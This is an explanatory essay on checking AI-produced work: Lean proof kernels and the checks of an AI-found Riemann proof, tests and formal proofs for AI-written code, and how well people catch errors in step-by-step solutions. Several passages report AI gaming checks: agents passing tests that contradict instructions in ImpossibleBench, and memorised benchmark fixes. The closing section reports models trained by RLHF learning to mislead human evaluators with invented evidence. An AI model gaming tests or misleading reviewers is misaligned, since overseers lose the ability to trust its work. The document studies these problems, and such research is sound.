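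### A kernel with a proof of its own

Error rates would not matter if a checker had no flaws. Breitner's first idea, on July 30, was a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory, which would make it a certifying algorithm. Within a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

The attempt produced a useful tool that constructs any of Lean's self-referring types from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the right rules. Paulson had wanted Lean's designers to do much the same work, but the tool is a separate program, and the official kernel keeps its built-in rules.

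Breitner then turned to a checker, con-leche, with a single proof covering everything it might accept. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Breitner's supervision as heavy. The proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. In Lean, statements are types and their proofs are objects of those types. A contradictory statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

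This is soundness in the strict sense, and it holds even against a proof designed to deceive the checker. Checking with con-leche is also fast. It takes about 100 seconds for the whole of Mathlib on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The theorem describes con-leche as written in Lean, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler may have bugs. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown how a mismatch of this sort can be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found an extreme input for which a basic text-handling function gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition did, and they derived the theorem from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an option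 that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, and listing the proof's axioms would have shown an extra one for that option.

To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers, which is a good reason to run both programs. But Kumar's proof got past two kernels through a different bug in each, and an attacker could try the same with two compilers. That would probably be harder than finding a gap in a kernel's rules, since the attacker would have to trigger both bugs using only the contents of a proof.

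Since October, Lean has come with the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command checks a project with all four and the official kernel. De Moura expected a full proof of lean4lean's correctness within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theory that proof needs.

### Checking the Riemann proof

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained this statement, so almost all the remaining doubt concerned the proof and the programs that checked it.

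*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results at MIT during the first day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that all five kernels had accepted the proof by the next day. The table combines the two accounts.

| Kernel | Origin | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Accepted every file on the first day and the exported proof by the second |
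| nanoda | Chris Bailey, independently, in Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Claude and Joachim Breitner, in Lean, with a soundness proof | Newest version accepted the export in just over three minutes on 64 threads |
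| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted by the second day |

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had at first given no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. They were incomplete, meaning that they could not accept every correct proof. Withholding a verdict is the right way to fail for a checker that prioritizes soundness. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition, and Sutherland ran it in its verified mode.

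The kernels read an export of about 62 gigabytes that contains definitions and proofs but no programs. They did not have to run any of Alpöge's code, so malicious instructions hidden in the source files could not have interfered with them. The source was written for Lean 4.33.1, which has the August kernel fixes but also the mismatch that Ilunga found. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, though, which rules out exploiting that mismatch.

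Anthropic's Claude was involved in almost every stage. It helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, and ran the checks for Sutherland through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used the same tool for a separate check at the University of Waterloo. With only these checks, a sceptic could reasonably have asked for one that did not involve Claude, but Bailey's nanoda also accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled the source and obtained the same export file. Sutherland published digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can confirm that they are checking the same proof.

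Repeating the fastest check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, far less than that of the machine Buzzard had to borrow for the Fermat proof. Larger projects may again be impractical to check. De Moura mentions one of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels will not work at that size.

### Where the checking stops

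The soundness proof for con-leche is itself a Lean proof, and the official kernel that checked it also accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Con-leche may therefore seem no more trustworthy than the kernel it was meant to improve on.

A mistake in con-leche's soundness proof would do harm only if con-leche also had a bug that the proof should have ruled out, and a false theorem triggered that bug. Other kernels can also recheck the soundness proof, and that work covers every theorem con-leche will ever check. Running con-leche on its own soundness proof would add little, because an unsound checker might accept a false proof that it is sound.

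The proof also assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable. Con-leche is meant to accept whatever Lean's rules allow, so a proof in Lean, without further assumptions, that Con-leche never accepts a contradiction would amount to a proof that Lean's rules are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Lean could prove this only if its rules were inconsistent. The assumption has to come from outside Lean, and set theory is a sensible source because most mathematicians already rely on it.

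Hales considers whether Lean's logic is reliable. In 1901 Russell found that early set theory allowed a contradictory object, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Type theory avoids the problem by making such a definition a grammatical error. Hales says the translations between type theory and set theory give mathematicians "some reassurance" that they are on familiar ground. That reassurance covers Lean's logic, but the failures of 2026 were in programs. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on Hales's post, describes a "summer of soundness bugs" and says that Hales and Terence Tao, who published the post, worry about whether people can trust the whole chain of verification. Both the reassurance and the worry seem justified, since nobody has found a contradiction in the logic but the programs have needed repeated repairs.

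Proof checkers also depend on compilers and computers. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the program that checks passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the same behaviour to that version, so a person could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. A compiler could in principle tamper with a proof checker in the same way, and no theorem about the checker's source code would reveal it. Faulty memory could also turn a rejection into an acceptance. Con-ron and nanoda help because they use a different compiler from con-leche. Repeating a check on other computers makes an undetected hardware fault much less likely, but neither measure makes an error impossible.

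Robert Pollack offered a practical way out of the regress in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). He separates whether something is a proof under the stated rules from whether the theorem means what people say it means. The first question is mechanical, and if the rules are simple enough, a doubter can write a program to answer it. The regress then stops at a checker that the doubter understands. Many people have written such checkers for Lean, and a public collection of them had 36 entries when Breitner wrote about it in December. Paulson's complaint still matters, because each extra rule in the kernel makes it harder for a doubter to write a correct checker. Lean's developers are now simplifying the rules, partly for this reason.

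Few mathematicians will run a kernel, let alone write one. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when the argument leaves no choice. Lean replaces the sceptic. Friedman finds this unsatisfying because mathematicians also learn by doubting a claim and trying to refute it, which they don't do if they only read that a check has passed.

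Most people who accept the Riemann proof rely on what others report, as they do with the Fermat proof, but anyone with a large enough computer can test these reports in a few minutes. Running con-leche would probably not satisfy Friedman, since it doesn't show why the theorem is true. An engineer or cryptographer who only needs to know that a theorem holds can do without that understanding.

For mathematicians who want more, Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI systems. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long. It derived the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduced that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it did not fully prove any of them. Readers of that draft who wanted to follow the whole argument still had to go to the Lean files for the rest.

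## Tests and formal proofs for AI-written software

Anyone who accepts an AI-written program relies on it to handle inputs that nobody has tried. Software usually comes with tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the result. A formal proof can cover every input, and AI systems have made such proofs much less work to write. Tests and proofs both require someone to state what the program should do, and most software has no ready-made definition like the one Mathlib has for the zeta function.

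### What a passed test shows

Suppose that a user asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a test checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. This function passes:

```
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return []
```

If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must therefore also require that each value occur as often in the output as in the input. If it checks only which values occur, a function that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 will pass. The corrected specification still sets no limit on running time, so a function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds the sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have more than two quintillion arrangements.

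A computer can quickly check any single output against the full specification, but the result applies only to that input. Tests on randomly chosen inputs can also put an upper bound on the overall failure rate. If a function fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 random tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n at that confidence level, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tests.

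This holds only for inputs of the kind tested. If each of the 300 lists contains ten whole numbers drawn at random between one and a billion, the chance that any list contains a repeated number is about 1 in 74,000. A function that drops repeats will therefore almost certainly pass, but it will fail on the ages of the children in almost any school class. Random tests also offer little protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that cause a failure.

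Testers can at least automate the search for such inputs. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks that a general property holds for each, such as that sorting a list keeps every element. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers such properties for existing code and then tests them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. People still had to review its findings by hand, because an apparent bug may only mean that the agent inferred the wrong property.

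### AI-written fixes that pass their tests

Much of the evidence on AI code and tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass both the tests that failed before the problem was fixed and tests that already passed. The system does not see these tests while it works.

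The people who maintain the projects would reject many AI-written patches that pass the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge or turn down. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without being told which patches came from AI. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had once accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

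The maintainers rejected some patches that fixed the problem because they were poorly styled or ignored the project's conventions. That matters to people who will maintain the code for years, but perhaps not to someone who needs a script once. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, and the tests should have caught those. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that each model completes half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval.

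That was the newest of the five models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The share of rejected patches may well be lower today, but the study still shows that maintainers judge patches on much that the tests do not cover.

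Tests can also reject good code. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not ask for. The original patch for one problem had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one.

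OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

A model can pass a faulty test because it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and that it recalled from the project's release notes. Such a pass is poor evidence of how the model will do on code it has never seen.

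OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. One review, in which AI agents did much of the work under human supervision, found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review by engineers found 249. Some tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Frontier models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks, though some of these may still be correct solutions that happened to fit the tests.

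Outside benchmarks, agents can often read and edit the tests they have to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so only a program that violated the instructions could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of realistic bug fixes and 2.9% of the time on a set of short programming problems.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

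Few developers write tests before asking an AI system for code, so the system often writes both. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence. The user has to check whether the tests match their intent, which may take as much effort as reading the code.

Suppose a user wants a list of customers sorted by surname, but asks only for a list "sorted by name". The model writes code that sorts by first name and a test that expects Ann Young to come before Bob Adams. The test passes because the code and the test are based on the same misreading.

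Suppose that of 1,000 AI-written programs, 50 are wrong because the model misread the request and another 50 because of slips in the code. If tests written by the same model catch 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, 55 wrong programs pass. Independent tests that caught 90% of both would let through only 10. If all 900 correct programs also pass, 5.8% of accepted programs are wrong with the model's own tests, compared with 1.1% with the independent tests. Adding more tests by the same model would not catch the misreadings.

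A few examples that the user writes before seeing the code can therefore be worth more than hundreds of generated tests. A second model that sees the request but not the code might also help, unless it misreads the request in the same way. But once the user has confirmed that a generated test expects the right result, the test can catch later changes that break the program, and nobody needs to check that requirement by hand again.

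### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, instead of testing examples. It used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of program code.

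In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing tests instead of writing specifications by hand. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. For each test, a short program called a harness passes the input to the library's functions.

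*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a harness into a theorem. The system compiles the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks that make the program crash if it uses memory invalidly. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version. An agent could cheat by removing any code that might crash, so the system penalises patches and logs them for audit.

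The project covered 239 harnesses, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. The comparison with seL4 is a little unfair to the older project, whose proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Most of the new proofs cover much less:

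| | What one proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | The calls that the harness makes | Other calls, or the same calls in another order |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the code itself checks) | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| Computer | A model of a single-threaded program on RISC-V and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, and programs that run several threads at once |
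| Version | The compiled program, including any patches by Claude | The original library, if it needed a patch |

Within these limits, the result is much stronger than any number of fuzzing runs. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, because trying to prove that a faulty program never crashes eventually exposes the fault. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

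Lim and colleagues built a small library to show what a proof of this kind can miss. One of its functions reads the next part of some data and should stop at the end, but it mistakenly limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If the data is 64 bytes long, a first read of 40 bytes works, but a second read of 40 bytes runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Rocq would rightly accept a proof that this harness never crashes, but an ordinary program that reads twice triggers the bug. Someone who knew only that the library was "verified" would have no reason to expect it to fail this way.

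Other bugs cause no crash, such as one that lets an online shop's customers see each other's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as software breaking the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses check more than crashes, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the proof then covers this too. But a pair of functions that leave every file unchanged would pass this check, much as the empty list passed the first sorting test. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, a much more demanding specification.

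The trusted base includes the harness, the exact theorem, the models of the processor and of Linux, the Rocq kernel, and the computer the kernel runs on. It does not include Claude or the compiler, the latter because the theorem is about the compiled program. But most people run these libraries on other processors, where a different compiler could introduce an error that the proof does not rule out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a program on x86, a type of processor much more widely used than RISC-V. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover such a Linux process from start to finish.

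### Proofs, tests and the difficulty of writing specifications

De Moura argues for proofs in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026). A programmer can write code in Lean, state the properties it should have and supply proofs of them. As with a mathematical theorem, the user then has to trust only Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs. With tests, the user has to trust that somebody chose the right inputs.

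Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". He thinks a nonsensical proof from a model does little harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He also considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, which looks too confident since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Still, kernel bugs are rare and developers can fix them. Specifications probably leave out something important much more often, and no kernel can detect the omission.

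De Moura's case is strongest where the specification is much shorter than the program. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, however long the program is, and a reader can understand both without looking at the code. But a complete formal statement of a shop's discount rules might be nearly as long as the program, and someone who misunderstands a rule can make the same mistake in both. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a web page that customers should find easy to use.

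Even where specifications are possible, people have to write a great many of them. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an open project to rule out a class of serious errors in the standard library of the programming language Rust. The project had verified 989 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions, or about 3%, against formal specifications of what each function requires and guarantees. A new version of the library appears every six weeks, so the specifications also need upkeep.

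AI systems can also write specifications, but this raises the same problem as having a model write the tests for its own code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, welcome this as a way of finding bugs but point out that it does not show that the code is correct. A proof about a formal model of the code applies to the code itself only if the formal model, which Claude wrote in this case, is accurate.

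Lim and colleagues want to keep the automatic proofs but start from better harnesses. In their design, the input determines which library functions the harness calls and in what order, so a proof about all inputs covers every permitted use of the library. In the example above, some inputs would cause two reads in a row, and the attempted proof would expose the bug. The harness must also exclude calls that break the library's rules, such as reading data after closing it, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. AI agents work out these rules from the code and its documentation, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand. This check matters because an agent that reads faulty code might mistake the fault for a rule. The group has released harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, since proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of calls are much harder to write.

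"Formally verified" can mean very different things, as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A buyer should ask for the statement that was proved and check that it rules out a few deliberately wrong programs. For example, if a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification for sorting, the specification is missing a condition.

Tests remain useful even when a program has a proof, because the specification it was proved against may be wrong. Few shop owners could read a formal specification of their discount rules, but any of them can say what a particular basket of goods should cost. If the owner expects $80 and the verified program charges $85, either the specification or the owner's idea of the rules is wrong.

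## How well people find errors in step-by-step solutions

Most answers from AI systems come with neither a formal proof nor a set of tests. When someone asks a question in mathematics, physics or finance, the system usually writes out its steps in words and symbols. The reader then has to check the steps, and may not notice a wrong one.

### Valid steps and the model's own route

A model asked to factor 8,051 might write that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. It may have found the factors this way, or it may have remembered them from its training data and made up the argument afterwards. The reader doesn't need to know which, because each equality is true either way.

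A derivation is *valid* if every step follows from the earlier steps and the stated assumptions. It is *faithful* if it records how the model actually reached its answer. Mathematicians have long relied on validity alone. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, note that mathematicians judge a proof independently of its author, and that authors often work out the parts of a proof in a very different order from the published one. Faithfulness alone does not help the reader much, since a model can accurately report reasoning that is wrong.

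Validity is enough only when the derivation is complete, because then a hidden motive can't make a false conclusion follow from true assumptions. If a model recommends a supplier and lists three true advantages, the list does not prove that this supplier is the best choice. An unstated preference for well-known brands may have determined which facts were listed, so the reader has reason to care how the model chose. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will answer other questions.

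A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps are valid, because two mistakes can cancel out. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check AI solutions with correct final answers, and found flawed reasoning in solutions from every model and every problem set they tested. Someone who wants to reuse the method therefore has to read the steps, even if the answer is known to be right.

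### Planted errors in school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured how often people notice a wrong step and whether the layout of the solution makes a difference. They used school mathematics problems with solutions of four to seven steps. Each of 125 undergraduates read ten solutions, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error:

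- a calculation error
- a counting error
- a wrong value taken from the problem
- a step that contradicts another
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- a wrong formula

The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Some read plain text. The others used one of three interactive layouts, which highlighted the quantities in colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. One kept the text, one turned it into simple code, and one drew a graph with arrows from the numbers in the problem to the result.

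| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than plain text in the first two columns. The three did not differ significantly in the share of solutions judged correctly, and no two layouts differed significantly in time. The paper reports identical overall test results for accuracy, finding the wrong step, and time, which looks like a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with plain text still support the two results on accuracy.

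For most kinds of error, students did somewhat better with the interactive layouts, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Each layout had only about 31 students, and each student saw only one example of each kind of error, so a gap of 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The experiment therefore can't show which errors a graph makes easier to see.

Zhou and colleagues describe the figures in the first column as error detection rates, but the figures also include verdicts on the one correct solution. Plain-text readers caught about 71% of the errors if they all accepted that solution and about 82% if they all rejected it, so their false acceptance rate was between 18% and 29%. For graph readers, it was between 5% and 16%. A student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout.

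Errors are much rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment, so false alarms matter more. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, a reader who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones will reject 40 wrong solutions and 95 correct ones, so most of the rejections will be mistakes. The experiment can't give a good estimate of how often people reject correct solutions, because each student saw only one. People may also read less carefully after a long run of correct solutions, and so miss more errors than these students did.

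The planted errors also differ from those strong models tend to make. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts graded proofs that eleven AI models had written for a mathematical olympiad. Models have since become far better at such problems, but even these older ones usually got their algebra and arithmetic right. Their most common fault was flawed logic, and they sometimes dismissed a crucial step as trivial. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so a reader could not rely on them to point out the weak places.

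### Students and mathematicians reading proofs

Checking one line at a time works less well for finding errors of logic. Selden and Selden gave eight mathematics students four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one of the four was a proof. At first, 46% of the students' judgments were correct and 28% were "unsure". After the students reread the arguments and discussed them with the interviewer, 81% were correct, though a student who called every argument invalid would have scored 75%.

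One of the faulty arguments assumes that n = 3m and shows that n² = 9m² is a multiple of 3. This proves the converse, that if n is divisible by 3, then so is n². Only two of the eight students rejected it at first, and one said she could "see it better than the rest". The students mostly checked the details of each line and missed that the argument began by assuming the conclusion. They improved during the interview, even though the interviewer, who was also their teacher, never told them which arguments were valid. Questions that make people look again may therefore help them find such errors, though eight students provide only weak evidence for this.

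Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). One of the three relies on the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does. A counterexample is 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted this argument.

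The two groups took about the same time, but eye tracking showed that they read differently. The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, probably to work out why one line follows from another. Authors usually leave out some of these reasons, and a reader who doesn't supply them can check every formula and still miss a gap.

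The mathematicians made no errors, but they gave only 36 verdicts on three short arguments. If those verdicts are treated as random tests, the result is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 8%. The rate could be higher for longer or subtler arguments.

On the other three arguments, the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. One of these starts from n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument omits this fact. Readers may accept the argument if they regard the fact as common knowledge, but will reject it if they think the fact is what the argument is supposed to prove. Five mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider the only real proof of the four. One of them complained that it had most of the ingredients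 but not in the right order.

Oversights explain only some of these disagreements. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians about one argument in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who had accepted it usually kept to their judgment after reading an objection from other mathematicians.

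The data do not show that mathematicians lack a common standard of proof, as Giaquinto (2016) argues. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical arguments were valid, but disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer.

The disputes over arguments in these studies are mostly about how much a proof may leave out or take for granted. The specification for a written derivation is therefore less exact than the one for a Lean proof, because whether a step "follows from the previous step" depends partly on what the reader knows. A reader can ask an AI system for a missing reason, but the reply makes the derivation longer and also has to be checked.

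### What happens in longer derivations

Let e be the chance that a step is wrong and d the chance that the reader notices a wrong step. If the steps are independent of each other, a derivation with n steps contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

and at least one error that the reader misses with probability

1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

The table assumes that one step in 200 is wrong, so e = 0.5%.

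| Steps | Derivations with an error | With a missed error, if the reader notices 80% | With a missed error, if the reader notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | 92% |

A reader who notices 80% of errors and rejects any derivation in which they find one would accept about 45% of the 200-step derivations. About 18% of those would still contain an error. To reduce that 18% to 1%, the reader would have to notice about 99% of errors, far more than the students did in any of these experiments.

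The model keeps d the same at every length, but d probably falls as solutions get longer, partly because readers tire. The plain-text readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment took about 12 seconds per step, so 200 steps would take them roughly 40 minutes without a break. Zhou and colleagues limited each student to ten solutions because earlier research had found that attention and accuracy decline during long checking tasks.

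Another reason is that a step may conflict with something much earlier. Step 170 may divide by a quantity that step 12 allowed to be zero, though each step may look fine on its own. Seven steps form only 21 pairs, but 200 steps form 19,900, so the reader can't compare them all and has to remember which earlier assumptions matter. Long derivations also have more room for structural errors like the one that misled the students, where a case is missing or the argument proves the wrong statement.

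A long solution does have some advantages for the reader. A wrong intermediate result may lead to an absurd one later, such as a negative distance, which is easier to spot than the original slip. An author can also divide a long argument into lemmas with exact statements, so that several people can check them separately. The reader then needs to remember only the statement of each lemma. Some mathematicians report reading a proof first for its overall structure and then for the details, although Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data showed no sign of this with the short proofs they used.

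None of these experiments measured how detection changes with length. To do that, researchers would have to plant the same kinds of error in solutions of different lengths and show the solutions to comparable readers. Zhou and colleagues left out longer solutions to avoid overburdening their participants. The 80% in the model is close to what people achieved on short school problems, but probably too optimistic for 200 steps of harder mathematics.

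Errors also survive in long arguments in published mathematics. Axiom found errors in papers on the finite simple groups, but all of them were correctable. A reader can therefore miss an error and still accept a true theorem, so the percentages in the table overstate the share of false conclusions. Some errors are fatal, however, like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawn papers. Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematicians check correctness in peer review, writes that they come to accept results that "stand the test of time" and that others use. Someone who needs to act on an AI system's derivation the same day can't wait that long.

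### When training rewards convincing the reader

Nobody had tried to hide the errors discussed so far. But developers often train models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This training can reward errors that the raters miss.

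*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

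| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators still used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

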